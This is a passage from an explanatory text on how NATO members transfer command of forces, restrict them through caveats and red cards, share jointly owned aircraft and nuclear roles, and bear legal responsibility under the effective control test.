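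The directive was presidential policy, so a later president can replace it. The underlying principle is harder to change, because the US Constitution makes the President commander-in-chief. Unlike the German rule, the Constitution does not require a vote before troops leave. Congress instead relies chiefly on its control of spending and on the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which limits how long a president may keep forces in hostilities without congressional authorisation.

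### Taking forces back

When an operation ends as planned, NATO returns authority through another transfer. Under NATO's 2025 doctrine, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe keeps operational command over the forces until he transfers authority back to each contributing country, except where a country never granted him operational command. The officer running the operation should keep operational control over the troops in the area throughout. The brigade stops operating, hands over or restores its camp, moves to the rear and then travels home.

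NATO treats this departure as a separate operation, to be planned from the beginning, because reversing the deployment plan will not work. The troops may have to leave through hostile territory, and the order in which units leave matters. If the brigade protects the road to the port, for instance, the other contingents will want it to stay until their convoys have passed.

A government may also want its troops back early. NATO's 2025 doctrine gives contributing countries final authority over rotation (replacing one contingent with another), in coordination with the NATO commander. Its rules on rotation and redeployment set no notice period or penalty for leaving. An agreement between NATO and a contributor can contain stricter terms, but the government still has full command and can order its soldiers home.

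Often a government lets its commitment expire. The Netherlands decided in 2007 that its troops would stop leading the NATO mission in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in 2010. In early 2010 NATO asked it to keep a smaller force there. The Dutch coalition government collapsed over the request, and the troops handed over command that August, as originally planned. Their allies still had to find replacements, but had more than two years' notice.

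Spain gave much less warning in March 2009, when its defence minister announced that Spanish troops would leave NATO's force in Kosovo by the end of the summer. Other members complained that Spain had not consulted them properly, and the US State Department said it was deeply disappointed. The dispute embarrassed the Spanish government, but its allies had no formal means of keeping its soldiers in Kosovo.

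Members can agree to stricter terms for withdrawing their forces. At the London conference of 1954, Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force, or forces of equivalent strength, on the European mainland. It also promised not to withdraw them against the wishes of a majority of the Brussels Treaty powers, who were to take SACEUR's views into account. Britain could withdraw forces without the majority's agreement in an acute overseas emergency, and it could ask the North Atlantic Council to review the financial terms if the cost put too much strain on its external finances. The promise helped to reassure France about German rearmament, which is probably why Britain accepted a limit that governments normally avoid.

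A government that withdraws may also find it hard to return. Greece took its forces out of NATO's integrated command structure in August 1974, after Turkey invaded Cyprus. It made that decision alone, but its return required the agreement of the other members, including Turkey, and took until October 1980.

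## What can a government still refuse after the transfer?

A government that objects to one order need not bring its whole contingent home. It can refuse that order and leave its troops in the operation. Suppose that our brigade is now in the northern province, under a NATO general who holds OPCON over it, and that he tells it to search a village at night. The government has four ways to stop or delay the search:

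- it banned night operations in writing when it transferred the brigade, which makes the ban a *caveat*;
- it told its officers privately to stay out of searches and did not tell NATO;
- its senior officer on the spot refuses this particular order on its behalf, which NATO officers call playing the *red card*, after the card a football referee shows to send off a player;
- that officer telephones the capital and waits for permission before he obeys.

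A NATO commander can plan around a government's written caveats, but he may not discover the government's other limits until he gives an order.

### Written and unwritten limits

Every contingent stays subject to its own country's laws on the use of force. In its 2025 doctrine, NATO accepts that governments will restrict their troops to comply with those laws, international obligations and national policy, and it asks them to report these restrictions, called caveats, early. For example, some members do not let their soldiers use deadly force to protect property. A commander who knows this can choose other troops to guard a fuel depot. NATO also warns commanders that governments may introduce caveats during an operation as their commitment to it changes.

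Governments are less open about their unofficial limits. The political scientists Saideman and Auerswald report in *Comparing Caveats* (2012) that NATO may learn of these only when events expose them. Violence in the town of Mitrovica after Kosovo declared independence in 2008 may have revealed several at once. Officers also told Saideman and Auerswald about "soft caveats", which units impose on themselves because they expect a political row at home. More than one senior commander called unstated caveats "insidious".

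*NATO at War*, the opening chapter of a later book by the same two authors, describes the range of restrictions. The most obvious ones limit where troops may serve and whether they may leave their sector to help an ally. Some contingents may only defend themselves. Others may not operate at night or in snow, or may not work with particular allies. Some governments forbid a commander to disperse a battalion in smaller units. This caveat gives the battalion much the same protection as NATO's definition of OPCON. Coalitions outside NATO have the same problem. In Iraq after the 2003 invasion, Japanese troops could not secure their own perimeter and relied on Dutch soldiers to do it, while a Thai battalion could not leave its camp.

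A government can get a similar result by controlling what equipment its troops may use. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the Clinton administration sent Apache attack helicopters to Albania but never authorised their use in combat in Kosovo or Serbia, even though NATO commanders thought they were the most useful weapon against Serb ground forces.

### Red cards and calls home

The red card covers orders that nobody foresaw when writing the caveats. According to *NATO at War*, an officer may play it if he considers an order illegal, contrary to his country's interests or excessively reckless.

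The red card has become routine in air operations. According to *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations* (Goddard, 2017), when a coalition commander considers a target, a red-card holder from each state whose equipment or personnel might take part usually considers it at the same time. Each holder needs the imagery and other intelligence, and takes advice from their own country's lawyers, partly because their state may be answerable for the attack. If a strike needs one country's bombers and another's tanker aircraft, either country can hold it up, at least until the commander finds a replacement. Goddard thinks good communications and well-rehearsed procedures can keep delays short.

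According to Utrecht University's summary of a 2019 article by Jacobsen and Saugmann, a country commits a red-card holder along with its jets, pilots and technicians. The holder has a team of legal and intelligence experts. Precision weapons have added to their work, because commanders now have more options and governments specify in greater detail which ones are acceptable.

Pilots usually have their own veto because they may see something the planners did not. In March 2011, shortly before NATO took command of the air campaign in Libya, British crews abandoned bombing missions because civilians were in the area. The crews were applying national rules in the air, and their decision is not evidence that London vetoed an allied order.

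Requiring troops to get permission from their capital can harm an operation even when permission is granted. In 2007 France began to let its military advisers leave the French areas with the Afghan battalions they trained, provided that they telephoned Paris first. After a large prison break in the summer of 2008, one French team and its battalion arrived about 24 hours late because they had needed permission. Canadian officers told Saideman and Auerswald that the delay had a significant effect on an important operation.

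### The national contingent commander

The national contingent commander usually holds the red card. He serves under a NATO commander but also applies instructions from his own capital. His soldiers must likewise comply with both the coalition's rules of engagement (its instructions on when to use force) and their own country's rules, as Goddard explains. In practice, they follow whichever rule is stricter.

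Canada's experience in Afghanistan shows how much depends on who holds the national post. In 2003 Major General Andrew Leslie was both deputy commander of the NATO-led force and commander of the Canadian contingent. He had to ask Ottawa before any operation that carried a significant chance of collateral damage, lethal force or heavy casualties, or whose failure might undermine the whole mission. Ottawa almost always agreed, often immediately. In 2004 Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, who led the NATO effort in Kabul, needed permission before exposing Canadians to "a higher degree of risk". Replies sometimes took a day or more, and a few times he had to look for other troops while Ottawa deliberated.

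Lieutenant General Rick Hillier, another Canadian, then commanded the entire force, but a colonel commanded the Canadian contingent. Although Hillier far outranked the colonel, Ottawa had given the colonel the national authority, so Hillier had to call Ottawa to overrule him. The colonel had strict instructions and often said no. Hillier called the Canadian battalion the "CAN'T BAT", a pun on its official abbreviation, CANBAT, and frequently used other countries' troops instead.

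A contingent commander can also ignore his own government. Colonel Roger Housen led the Belgian contingent from October 2003 to March 2004. His duties included collecting heavy weapons from Afghan factions, which took him to the dangerous Panjshir Valley, north of Kabul. Belgium allowed its troops to work only at the force's headquarters and Kabul airport, and no other country would provide an escort. When the Belgian defence minister refused to make an exception, Housen took Belgian soldiers anyway. *NATO at War* reports that Housen said in 2007 that the Belgian government could not check and would have found out only if somebody had died.

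### The airfield at Pristina, June 1999

The best-known refusal came at the end of NATO's 11-week air war over Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. A NATO-led peacekeeping force under the British lieutenant general Mike Jackson was about to enter Kosovo when a Russian unit from the international peacekeeping force in Bosnia headed for the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, to get there first. General Wesley Clark, the American SACEUR, feared that the Russians would claim their own sector and that NATO would lose control of the mission.

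According to a Newsweek report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1999), Clark ordered an airborne assault to take the airfield, and Jackson refused to carry it out. By 12 June the Russians held the airfield, and Clark ordered the leading British troops to block the runways so that transport aircraft could not bring reinforcements. James Blunt, the officer leading those troops, questioned the order because it went far beyond the expected mission, and Jackson supported him.

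Jackson told Clark that he was not going to start the Third World War for him. Graham King's website reproduces a longer version of the exchange, in which Jackson also denied that Clark had the authority to give the order. Clark answered that he had it as Supreme Allied Commander Europe and that NATO's secretary-general supported him, but Jackson still refused.

Clark called General Charles Guthrie, the chief of the British defence staff, who sided with Jackson. Clark also asked Admiral James Ellis, the American head of NATO's southern command and Jackson's immediate superior, to land helicopters on the runways. Ellis referred the request to Washington, according to The Spectator (1999). General Hugh Shelton, the most senior American officer, conferred with Guthrie, and neither Washington nor London endorsed Clark's plan. NATO and Russia negotiated instead, and Russian troops joined the peacekeeping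 force without a sector of their own.

The accounts disagree about who refused. In *NATO at War*, Jackson plays the red card himself. The Spectator reports that he "did not exactly refuse" but made it clear that the French, American and finally British national commanders were playing theirs. In Newsweek, Ellis objects that Jackson would not like the helicopter plan, and the quoted passage does not mention Washington. The difference matters because Jackson commanded the whole force, not only its British part, and NATO's chain of command gave him no veto over SACEUR. He could refuse as a British officer with London's backing, or report that the governments whose troops he needed had refused.

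Clark acknowledged in his memoir that nations "had the right to override orders at any time". As SACEUR, he could not compel a member to use its troops, even with the secretary-general's support, and Washington withheld its helicopters although he was an American. The Beauvais agreement of 1918 had left open whether a general must obey a disputed order while his government decides. Jackson did not obey at Pristina, but the case does not show that a general may defy SACEUR on his own judgement. The British government could have ordered Jackson to block the runways, and his refusal held because Guthrie backed it.

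### How far did caveats restrict the force in Afghanistan?

In 2003 NATO took over the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), which had been protecting Kabul, and by the end of 2006 it had extended the mission across Afghanistan. The first real test outside Kabul came in 2006, when rioters attacked a Norwegian team in the north-western city of Meymana. The Norwegians called for help, but caveats kept nearby troops, chiefly Germans, in their own areas. The British, who were then moving into the south, eventually sent a relief force. *NATO at War* quotes a senior American general as saying that "it was a near thing".

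That November, according to OODA Loop's *Restrictions on NATO troops in Afghanistan*, ISAF had about 32,000 troops in 37 national contingents, and its commanders complained that caveats were holding back the fight against the Taliban. NATO's leaders met in Riga hoping to remove many of the caveats, but had limited success. Between 2006 and 2008, senior officers at SHAPE put the number of known restrictions between 50 and 80.

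In her doctoral thesis, *Fighting Against Allies*, Kingsley (2014) found more than 200 caveats between 2002 and 2012. Governments usually classify their caveats, and she drew partly on American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011. Her total need not conflict with the officers' figures, because it covers a decade and they were describing the restrictions they knew of at the time. She also found that caveats bound about a quarter of the force throughout, even as its size changed. That share is more informative than the count, since a single ban on leaving the north could matter more than a dozen small restrictions.

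Kingsley concludes that caveats delayed ISAF's objectives, divided the coalition and helped the insurgents. She judged their effects by unity of effort, and contingents with different rules will nearly always do worse by that standard than contingents with the same rules. Her thesis is therefore good evidence that caveats made ISAF harder to run. It is weaker evidence that they caused the campaign's slow progress, because ISAF had other serious problems, including the drug trade and its relations with Pakistan and the Afghan president, and there was no ISAF without caveats to compare it with.

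### Why did some governments restrict their troops more?

Saideman and Auerswald asked why some contingents had more freedom than others in the same operation. They interviewed about 85 senior officials and officers, including a former prime minister, two former defence ministers and two ISAF commanders. They graded the caveats of the 16 countries with more than 500 troops in Afghanistan in December 2009, mainly by where the troops could go and whether they could take part in offensive operations. The table shows their grades and how they grouped the governments.

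| Type of government | Tight caveats | Medium | Medium, then loose | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | None | Denmark |
| President, or a single governing party | Romania, Spain | Australia | Canada, France | Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

One explanation for caveats is bargaining within coalition governments. A coalition needs the consent of several parties before it can send troops. The party that likes the mission least can demand conditions, and the keener parties accept them because otherwise the troops may not go or the government may fall. Those conditions become caveats, which are hard to change later because the parties would have to agree again.

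Germany fits this account well. The Bundestag's mandates largely kept German troops in northern Afghanistan, although the defence minister could send some elsewhere temporarily. When an Afghan battalion with German advisers went to fight in another region, the advisers stayed behind. Germany had also added a remark to NATO's rules of engagement prohibiting its soldiers from using lethal force unless an attack was under way or imminent, so they could not fire on retreating fighters. Officials gave several reasons for such limits, including that ministers were anticipating parliament's reaction. In 2009, as violence in the north increased, the defence minister removed some restrictions. Members of the Bundestag's defence committee were surprised to learn of this in July.

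A president or a prime minister with a majority does not need another party's consent, and may impose many limits or none. Saideman and Auerswald found that the choice depended on whether the leader cared more about results or about how the troops behaved, and that earlier experience shaped this preference. President Jacques Chirac of France kept most of his conventional troops in Kabul, which was fairly safe. His successor, Nicolas Sarkozy, wanted more influence in NATO and in 2008 sent a battalion to the more dangerous area of Kapisa.

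In Canada the politicians left almost all decisions about caveats to the chief of the defence staff. General Ray Henault, who held the post until 2005, remembered the scandal of 1993, when Canadian soldiers in Somalia beat a prisoner to death, and gave his commanders little discretion. His replacement, Hillier, had found tight limits deeply frustrating in the Balkans and in Kabul. Hillier let contingent commanders act first and explain later. One of them, Brigadier General David Fraser, said that everything he did was "notification, not approval".

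Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Past terrorist attacks do not explain the pattern, since Spanish troops had tight caveats although terrorists linked to al-Qaeda killed 191 people in Spain in 2004, while Polish troops had loose ones although Poland had suffered no such attack. Public opinion does not explain it either. On average, only 21% of Poles and 18% of Turks supported the mission, but Turkish troops worked under far more restrictions. National culture changes too slowly to explain why Canada and France changed their rules within a few years.

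Sixteen countries is a small sample, however, and some of the groupings are debatable. Turkey's last coalition government lost power in 2002, before NATO took over ISAF, so Turkey would fit better among the single-party governments. Australia, by Saideman and Auerswald's own account, had a coalition until 2007. If the two countries switch groups, the main contrast remains, with five of the eight countries in the second group having loose caveats by 2009, against one of the eight coalitions. Canada is harder to classify. It had minority governments from 2004, which might have had to bargain as coalitions do. Saideman and Auerswald reply that the opposition parties were too divided to impose conditions. That is plausible, but a theory that can put minority governments in either group is harder to test.

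The grades also involve judgement. The article rates Romania's caveats as tight, but the later book, *NATO in Afghanistan* (Auerswald and Saideman, 2014), rates them as medium. The book draws on more than 250 interviews and reaches the same broad conclusion about coalitions as the article.

### Do caveats do more harm than good?

General John Craddock, SACEUR from 2006 to 2009, said that caveats "increase the risk to every service member deployed in Afghanistan" and called them a detriment to command and unity of effort. If some contingents cannot attack or leave their sectors, a commander has fewer troops for the dangerous places and has to keep sending the same ones. By the end of 2009, Canada had lost 138 soldiers in action from a contingent of about 2,800, while Germany had lost 29 from about 4,200. Most of that gap reflects where the troops were stationed, and Germany's caveats helped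 keep its troops in the quieter north. When France moved its battalion to Kapisa, the Americans could shift some units from the east to the south, where the need was greatest.

The main defence of caveats is that NATO could not assemble a force without them. The Council decides by consensus, and SACEUR cannot requisition troops. According to *NATO at War*, governments would vote against most operations if approving one meant taking full part in it. The coalition could instead apply its strictest member's rules to everyone. Goddard points out that this would be simpler but would stop the other members from doing things they consider lawful. Germany's ban on attacks, for example, would have covered the Americans as well.

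The Libyan campaign supports this defence. Saideman (2009) argued that caveats reflected profound disagreement among the allies over the use of force, and thought NATO was unlikely to agree on operations outside its own area in the near to medium future. Less than two years later, NATO agreed to take command of the air campaign in Libya. Germany and several other members took no part in the bombing. They still disagreed about using force, but they did not have to block the operation to stay out of it.

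It is harder to establish whether a government would have made a particular contribution without a particular caveat, because researchers can only observe what it did with the caveat in place. Canada and Germany offer some evidence. Canada's military leaders set its early limits, and parliament had not insisted on them. When Hillier lifted them, Canada kept its troops in Afghanistan and fought its heaviest battles since the Korean War, so it had evidently not needed those limits to take part. Germany's caveats came out of bargaining over mandates that parliament had to renew each year, so it is much more credible that Germany would have sent fewer troops or none without them.

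A restricted contingent may or may not be worth having. It can hold a quiet sector and free other troops to fight, but it also takes up space and supplies. Some officers called the most restricted contingents "rations-consumers". Neither Kingsley nor Saideman and Auerswald measured whether ISAF would have done better without restricted contingents.

The case against unstated limits and slow calls home is stronger. A commander who knows beforehand that the Germans will not leave the north can arrange for someone else to rescue the Norwegians, but he cannot if he learns of the restriction during the riot. A government that almost always says yes, as Ottawa did to Leslie, could give its officer the authority in advance and require a call only for the few operations it might refuse.

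## Who directs equipment that allies own or operate together?

A government that lends NATO a brigade can order it home, because the soldiers and their vehicles belong to that one country. If several allies buy an aircraft together, none of them has full command of it. Each crew member remains under the full command of their own country, so Germany can call home a German radar operator but cannot take the aircraft.

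Operational control covers missions and movements, but not decisions to modernise an aircraft, sell it or lend it to an outsider. A government that lends a brigade keeps such decisions because it has *residual control*, the right to decide everything that an agreement does not expressly assign to someone else. Joint owners must instead settle in advance whether to name someone to decide or to decide together each time.

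The table compares four arrangements. Several countries jointly own NATO's radar aircraft and the C-17 transports. In the European Air Transport Command and in nuclear sharing, each aircraft or bomb belongs to one country, but using it involves several. The Netherlands takes part in all four and could withhold something different in each.

| Arrangement | Owner | Who gives tasks | How members share the use | What a dissenting member can withhold |
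|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's AWACS radar aircraft | NATO | SACEUR's chain of command | Missions for the whole Alliance | Its crew members, or its consent to a new mission |
| Strategic Airlift Capability | Twelve countries jointly | Each member, through the wing that flies the aircraft | Flying hours in proportion to payment | Its own hours |
| European Air Transport Command | Each member owns its aircraft | The multinational command | Members exchange flights and other services | Its aircraft, or its consent to one mission |
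| Nuclear sharing | The US owns the bombs, the host country its aircraft | SACEUR, after political approval | Joint planning, with no shares | The US: bombs and codes. The host: aircraft and pilots |

### The radar aircraft that NATO owns

An AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) is an unarmed aircraft that uses a large radar to track distant aircraft and direct fighters towards them. According to NATO's *AWACS*, updated in July 2026, the fleet of 14 Boeing E-3As is one of the few military assets that NATO itself owns and operates. The allies agreed to buy 18 of the aircraft in 1978, and the participating countries have since spent or committed about $13 billion.

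Sixteen countries are full members of the programme: Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Spain, Turkey and the United States. Their joint organisation oversees the programme and reports to the North Atlantic Council. They are paying $1 billion for a modernisation that should keep the aircraft flying until 2035. An agency in the Dutch town of Brunssum manages the work and shares responsibility for certifying the aircraft as fit to fly. The sixteen therefore jointly make many of the decisions a government would make about its own aircraft.

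SACEUR directs the aircraft, which fly from Geilenkirchen in Germany, and the commander of the force reports to him. NATO also describes the force as carrying out missions "as instructed by" the agency in Brunssum, which is hard to reconcile with that chain of command. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) supports the view that SACEUR is in charge. It includes the force among the standing parts of the NATO Command Structure and assigns an officer in the air command to supervise operational control of the aircraft in peacetime.

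NATO's AWACS fleet works for the Alliance as a whole, and no member has a quota of flights. Members can limit a mission when they agree to it. In February 2016, at the United States' request, NATO's defence ministers decided in principle to help the coalition fighting the Islamic State group. The first AWACS flight in direct support took place that October. The aircraft stayed over Turkey or in international airspace and did not coordinate air strikes or control fighters. These limits applied to the aircraft and everyone aboard, unlike caveats set by a single country.

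A member that dislikes a mission can oppose it in the Council or keep its own people off the flights. An E-3A has a flight crew of three and about 12 people who operate the radar and other mission systems. The squadrons draw crew from 19 countries, so at least three of them contribute without being full members of the programme.

### Germany's crews over Turkey in 2003

In February 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Turkey, which borders Iraq, felt threatened and asked its NATO allies for consultations. NATO sent two AWACS aircraft to the Turkish base at Konya and later added two more. Germans made up about a third of the crews and took part in all 105 flights. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder told the Bundestag that the flights were routine and strictly defensive, so they did not need its approval. The opposition Free Democrats proposed a resolution demanding a vote on the deployment.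 It was defeated by 303 votes to 274, and they took the government to court.

They won five years later, when the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) found that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights. The government had argued that parliament's original approval of the NATO treaty covered the everyday work of integrated units until they used force. No Iraqi aircraft had entered Turkish airspace, and the AWACS crews had never directed a fighter into combat.

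The court asked whether there had been a well-founded expectation that German soldiers would become involved in fighting. This required concrete evidence of danger, not just a theoretical possibility, and the use of force had to be close. The judges found that both conditions were met. On 19 March 2003 NATO had approved rules that let its forces attack aircraft entering Turkish airspace with recognisably hostile intent. Surveillance had also increased from between eight and ten hours a day to 24.

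The aircraft were unarmed, but their crews could pass the track of an incoming missile to Patriot batteries on the ground or guide fighters to a target. The court held that soldiers who supply information that immediately directs the use of weapons are involved in an armed operation. It also refused to judge each crew member's job separately from the system as a whole. A government therefore could not avoid a vote by giving its people only the unarmed jobs.

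The judges were also concerned that if Iraq had attacked, NATO would have responded almost automatically, leaving the Bundestag no chance to decide beforehand. It could only have ordered the Germans out afterwards. Lieutenant General Johann-Georg Dora, who had commanded the AWACS unit from 2000 to 2003, testified that even this was "purely hypothetical". Germany supplied too many crew members, and the command alternated between Germany and the United States. If the Germans had left, he said, NATO would have had to end the whole operation.

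Yet Schröder's government had repeatedly promised to withdraw its crews if Turkey joined the war. According to Dora, keeping that promise would have deprived its allies of radar cover. The court concluded that a vote before deployment harms an alliance less than a withdrawal halfway through the deployment.

### Germany's crews and Libya in 2011

In March 2011 Germany withdrew its crew members from an AWACS mission, but the radar aircraft stayed with NATO and kept flying. Germany had abstained when the United Nations Security Council authorised force in Libya, and it then decided to send no soldiers. SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011) reports that Germany took four ships and their 550 soldiers back under national command and removed 60 to 70 soldiers from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean.

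In *Speech by Foreign Minister Guido Westerwelle to the German Bundestag*, Westerwelle (2011) said that keeping Germans on those flights would be unconstitutional after the decision to send no soldiers to Libya. He did not mention the 2008 judgment, but his conclusion fits it. He also said that the aircraft could not operate off Libya unless the Germans were replaced. The government therefore offered crews for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, so that the people already working there could move to the Libyan mission.

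The Bundestag approved the exchange by 407 votes to 113, with 32 abstentions, as Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011) reported. It provided for 300 more soldiers in Afghanistan, within the existing ceiling of 5,350. Germany kept its soldiers out of the Libya campaign but helped NATO keep using its AWACS radar aircraft there. Those aircraft went on to control all the Alliance's aircraft over Libya and sent orders to its combat aircraft in real time.

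Westerwelle had reason to stress how badly NATO needed German crews, because he was asking for votes to send them to Afghanistan. But two days earlier he had acknowledged that, according to NATO's experts, NATO could manage the Afghan flights without Germans. He said Libya had changed the situation. NATO seems to have been able to do without German crews on one mission but not both. If Germany had refused both, NATO would have had to find other crews or cut back its flights.

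Germany may have a different share of the crews on the next aircraft. In July 2026, 11 allies announced a joint purchase of up to 10 Saab GlobalEye aircraft to replace part of the fleet. Seven of them (Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Romania) belong to the present programme, and four (Canada, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden) do not. Nine present members, including the United States, Italy and Turkey, are not among the buyers. Their people might still fly on the new aircraft, but if countries supply crew in proportion to what they pay, NATO will depend more heavily on the 11 buyers for crews.

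NATO also plans to link its own aircraft with surveillance systems on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space that belong to individual members or groups of them. Some members would then have more to withhold than crews. A country could presumably withhold data from its own satellite, and a satellite would be harder to replace than a radar operator.

### C-17 transports and shares of flying hours

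The Strategic Airlift Capability (SAC) flies three Boeing C-17s, large long-range cargo aircraft, from Pápa in Hungary. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Heavy Airlift Wing Hits 12,000 Flight Hours* lists the programme's 12 members: Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland, Hungary, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden and the United States. All 12 now belong to NATO, although Finland and Sweden did not when the programme began. NATO's *Strategic airlift*, updated in July 2023, still gives the number of participants as 12.

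Members share the aircraft by dividing up 3,165 flying hours a year. The United States has 1,000 of them, more than any other member, according to Defence and Security, and each country can use its hours for its own missions without consulting the rest. The American shares of funding and staff are similar, at about 30% of the funding and 41 of the wing's 131 posts, according to Defense Industry Daily's *SALIS’ Sibling*. The Netherlands expected to pay about €10–15 million a year over 30 years for 500 hours annually.

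Each member decides whether a trip is worth the flight hours, and its single point of contact sends a request to the multinational wing that operates the aircraft. The wing then schedules the flight and plans the mission. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Team Airlift*, the wing's commander had to make sure that every country got its fair share of hours.

If the Netherlands wants to fly helicopters to an operation that Poland opposes, Poland can withhold its own flying hours, but the Dutch can still use theirs. Members can disagree about a war and still share the aircraft because one country's cargo flight does not commit the others to anything. An AWACS fleet would be much harder to divide this way. Radar cover over Libya served every aircraft in the campaign, so a member could not opt out of it merely by leaving its own hours unused.

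Supplying essential staff can still give a country more control over shared aircraft than its share of flying hours does. *Multinational C-17 Finds Full Capability Slow Going*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that at the start of the wing's second year, only a third of its people had extensive experience with the C-17 and every mission needed an American pilot. The United States owned less than a third of the hours but could have stopped every flight by withdrawing its pilots. Two pilots from other countries were then training to command the aircraft, which would reduce that dependence. The wing reached full capability in November 2012, and a year later it passed 12,000 flying hours on a combined Finnish, Swedish and Norwegian mission (Tuokko, 2013, *Heavy Airlift Wing C-17s reach 12,000 flight hours*).

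The members' agreement runs until 2038. Jennings reported in *SAC to decide on extending Heavy Airlift Wing* that they were considering an extension, other types of aircraft and new members. New members would not by themselves make it harder to agree on each flight, since members do not vote on one another's missions, but they would leave fewer flying hours for each country unless they also paid for more.

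### Transport aircraft that governments can take back

The European Air Transport Command (EATC), a non-NATO body at Eindhoven in the Netherlands, directs aircraft that its members continue to own. Its members in 2021 were Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain. In an undated account of Italy's 31 aircraft, EATC put the combined fleet at more than 220, over 60% of Europe's military transport aircraft.

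Liboureau's *EATC a successful example for pooling sharing* explains that each member transfers operational control of its assigned aircraft to EATC. EATC then plans the missions, gives the aircraft their tasks and controls the flights. A Spanish aircraft already going in the right direction can carry Dutch freight, so neither country needs to send a second aircraft half empty. Members repay one another in services instead of money.

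EATC's *The business model* promises member governments access to their aircraft "at any moment" and allows them to revoke the transfer at any time. Liboureau calls this arrangement a "conditioned relinquishment of sovereignty". Italy, for example, can revoke the transfer temporarily for one aircraft or several. If the Dutch government suddenly needed a transport to evacuate its citizens from a war, it could take back one aircraft and leave the others with EATC, which would then have to rearrange transport for whatever that aircraft was due to carry.

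A member can also refuse a single mission without withdrawing the aircraft from EATC. Each member's red-card holder is the senior officer who represents it at the command, according to Military Technology's *EATC* (2021). A committee of the members' air chiefs ranks above the red-card holders and is EATC's highest decision-making body.

EATC has an interest in telling members that they can leave easily, but leaving may be harder in practice. Germany disbanded its own air transport command in Münster in 2010, when EATC began work. A government that has done this could take back its aircraft and crews but would no longer have the headquarters that planned their missions. It could manage an evacuation with one aircraft more easily than it could run its whole fleet again. Every member can revoke the transfer, but that right is more useful to a country that has kept its own planners.

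### American bombs on allied aircraft

Under nuclear sharing, the United States stores nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, and some allies train to deliver them in a war. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands provide *dual-capable aircraft*, which can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Turkey reportedly hosts American bombs too, though it is less clear whether its own aircraft still have a nuclear role. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join the mission.

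The bombs belong to the United States, and American personnel keep them in peacetime. Each bomb has a *permissive action link*, a lock that prevents anyone from arming it without a code that the United States controls. A host country's pilot who somehow took off with a locked bomb could drop it but should not be able to cause a nuclear explosion.

President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. Members of the US Congress had visited NATO bases in 1960 and found bombs already loaded on allied fighters, guarded by a lone American sentry. The United States had legal custody, but an allied pilot might have been able to take off with a usable weapon. The locks made American control less dependent on the sentry.

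NATO's procedure for a nuclear mission requires political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, to which every member except France belongs. The US president must also authorise the use of American weapons. American personnel would release the bombs and the codes only after both approvals, and the host government would still have to let its pilots fly. Under the 2026 air doctrine, SACEUR gives tasks directly to dual-capable aircraft in nuclear operations. France, which has its own nuclear force, recorded that it would not adopt this provision. SACEUR would still need the president's authorisation to use the bombs and the host government's consent for its pilots to fly.

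Neither the United States nor the host can therefore deliver an American bomb on the host's aircraft without the other's consent. The host can withhold its aircraft, pilots and base, and the United States can withhold the bombs and the codes. The American veto is stronger, because the United States could still use its own bombers, missiles or submarines if the Netherlands refused, whereas the Netherlands would have no other source of nuclear weapons if the United States refused.

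Critics argue that the arrangement conflicts with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The United States replies that it keeps control in peacetime and that the treaty would no longer apply after a decision to go to war. Critics answer that the treaty contains no such exception, and that allied pilots train in peacetime for a mission that would require the transfer.

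The locks also have limits. They can stop someone who seizes a bomb from using it quickly, but a government that kept one long enough might take it apart and reuse the nuclear material, so the United States needs guards as well as codes. Once an allied aircraft has taken off with an unlocked bomb, the United States can no longer stop the attack by withholding the code. It would have to rely on the pilot to receive and obey an order to turn back.

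## Who is legally responsible for what transferred forces do?

Suppose our brigade searches the village at night on the NATO general's orders, and its soldiers then hold a villager for months without charge. The villager could blame the brigade's country or NATO. If the United Nations Security Council authorised the operation, he might also blame the UN. Lawyers use the term *attribution* for the question of whose act the detention was.

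A state or organisation is legally responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaks an obligation that binds it. Coalition members have signed different treaties, so, as Goddard points out, the same act can be lawful for one member and unlawful for another. If the detention is attributable to two states, a court has to judge it separately under each state's obligations.

A state is normally responsible for what its soldiers do on duty, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. That may change if it places them at the disposal of another state or an international organisation. Responsibility shifts to another state only if the soldiers are under that state's exclusive direction and control. For soldiers lent to an international organisation such as NATO, the test is *effective control*.

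### The effective control test

The best-known statement of this test is Article 7 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that drafts and develops international law. Under Article 7, the conduct of armed forces that a state lends to an organisation counts as the organisation's "if the organization exercises effective control over that conduct".

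The test therefore applies to the particular act, here the detention, rather than to the brigade in general, and it depends on the facts. A document that transfers OPCON to NATO is evidence of who was in charge, but a court may find that somebody else made the decision. An agreement about who pays does not settle who is responsible either. The UN's model agreement with troop contributors makes the UN liable to outsiders and lets it recover the money from a contributor whose troops were grossly negligent. The victim has not signed that agreement, so the agreement cannot remove his claim against whoever is responsible under the general rules.

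Transferred troops fall under Article 7 because their own government keeps the power to discipline them. If a state hands an official over completely, his acts belong to the organisation alone. But soldiers whose own country can still punish and prosecute them remain partly that country's agents, so responsibility for each act depends on who controlled it.

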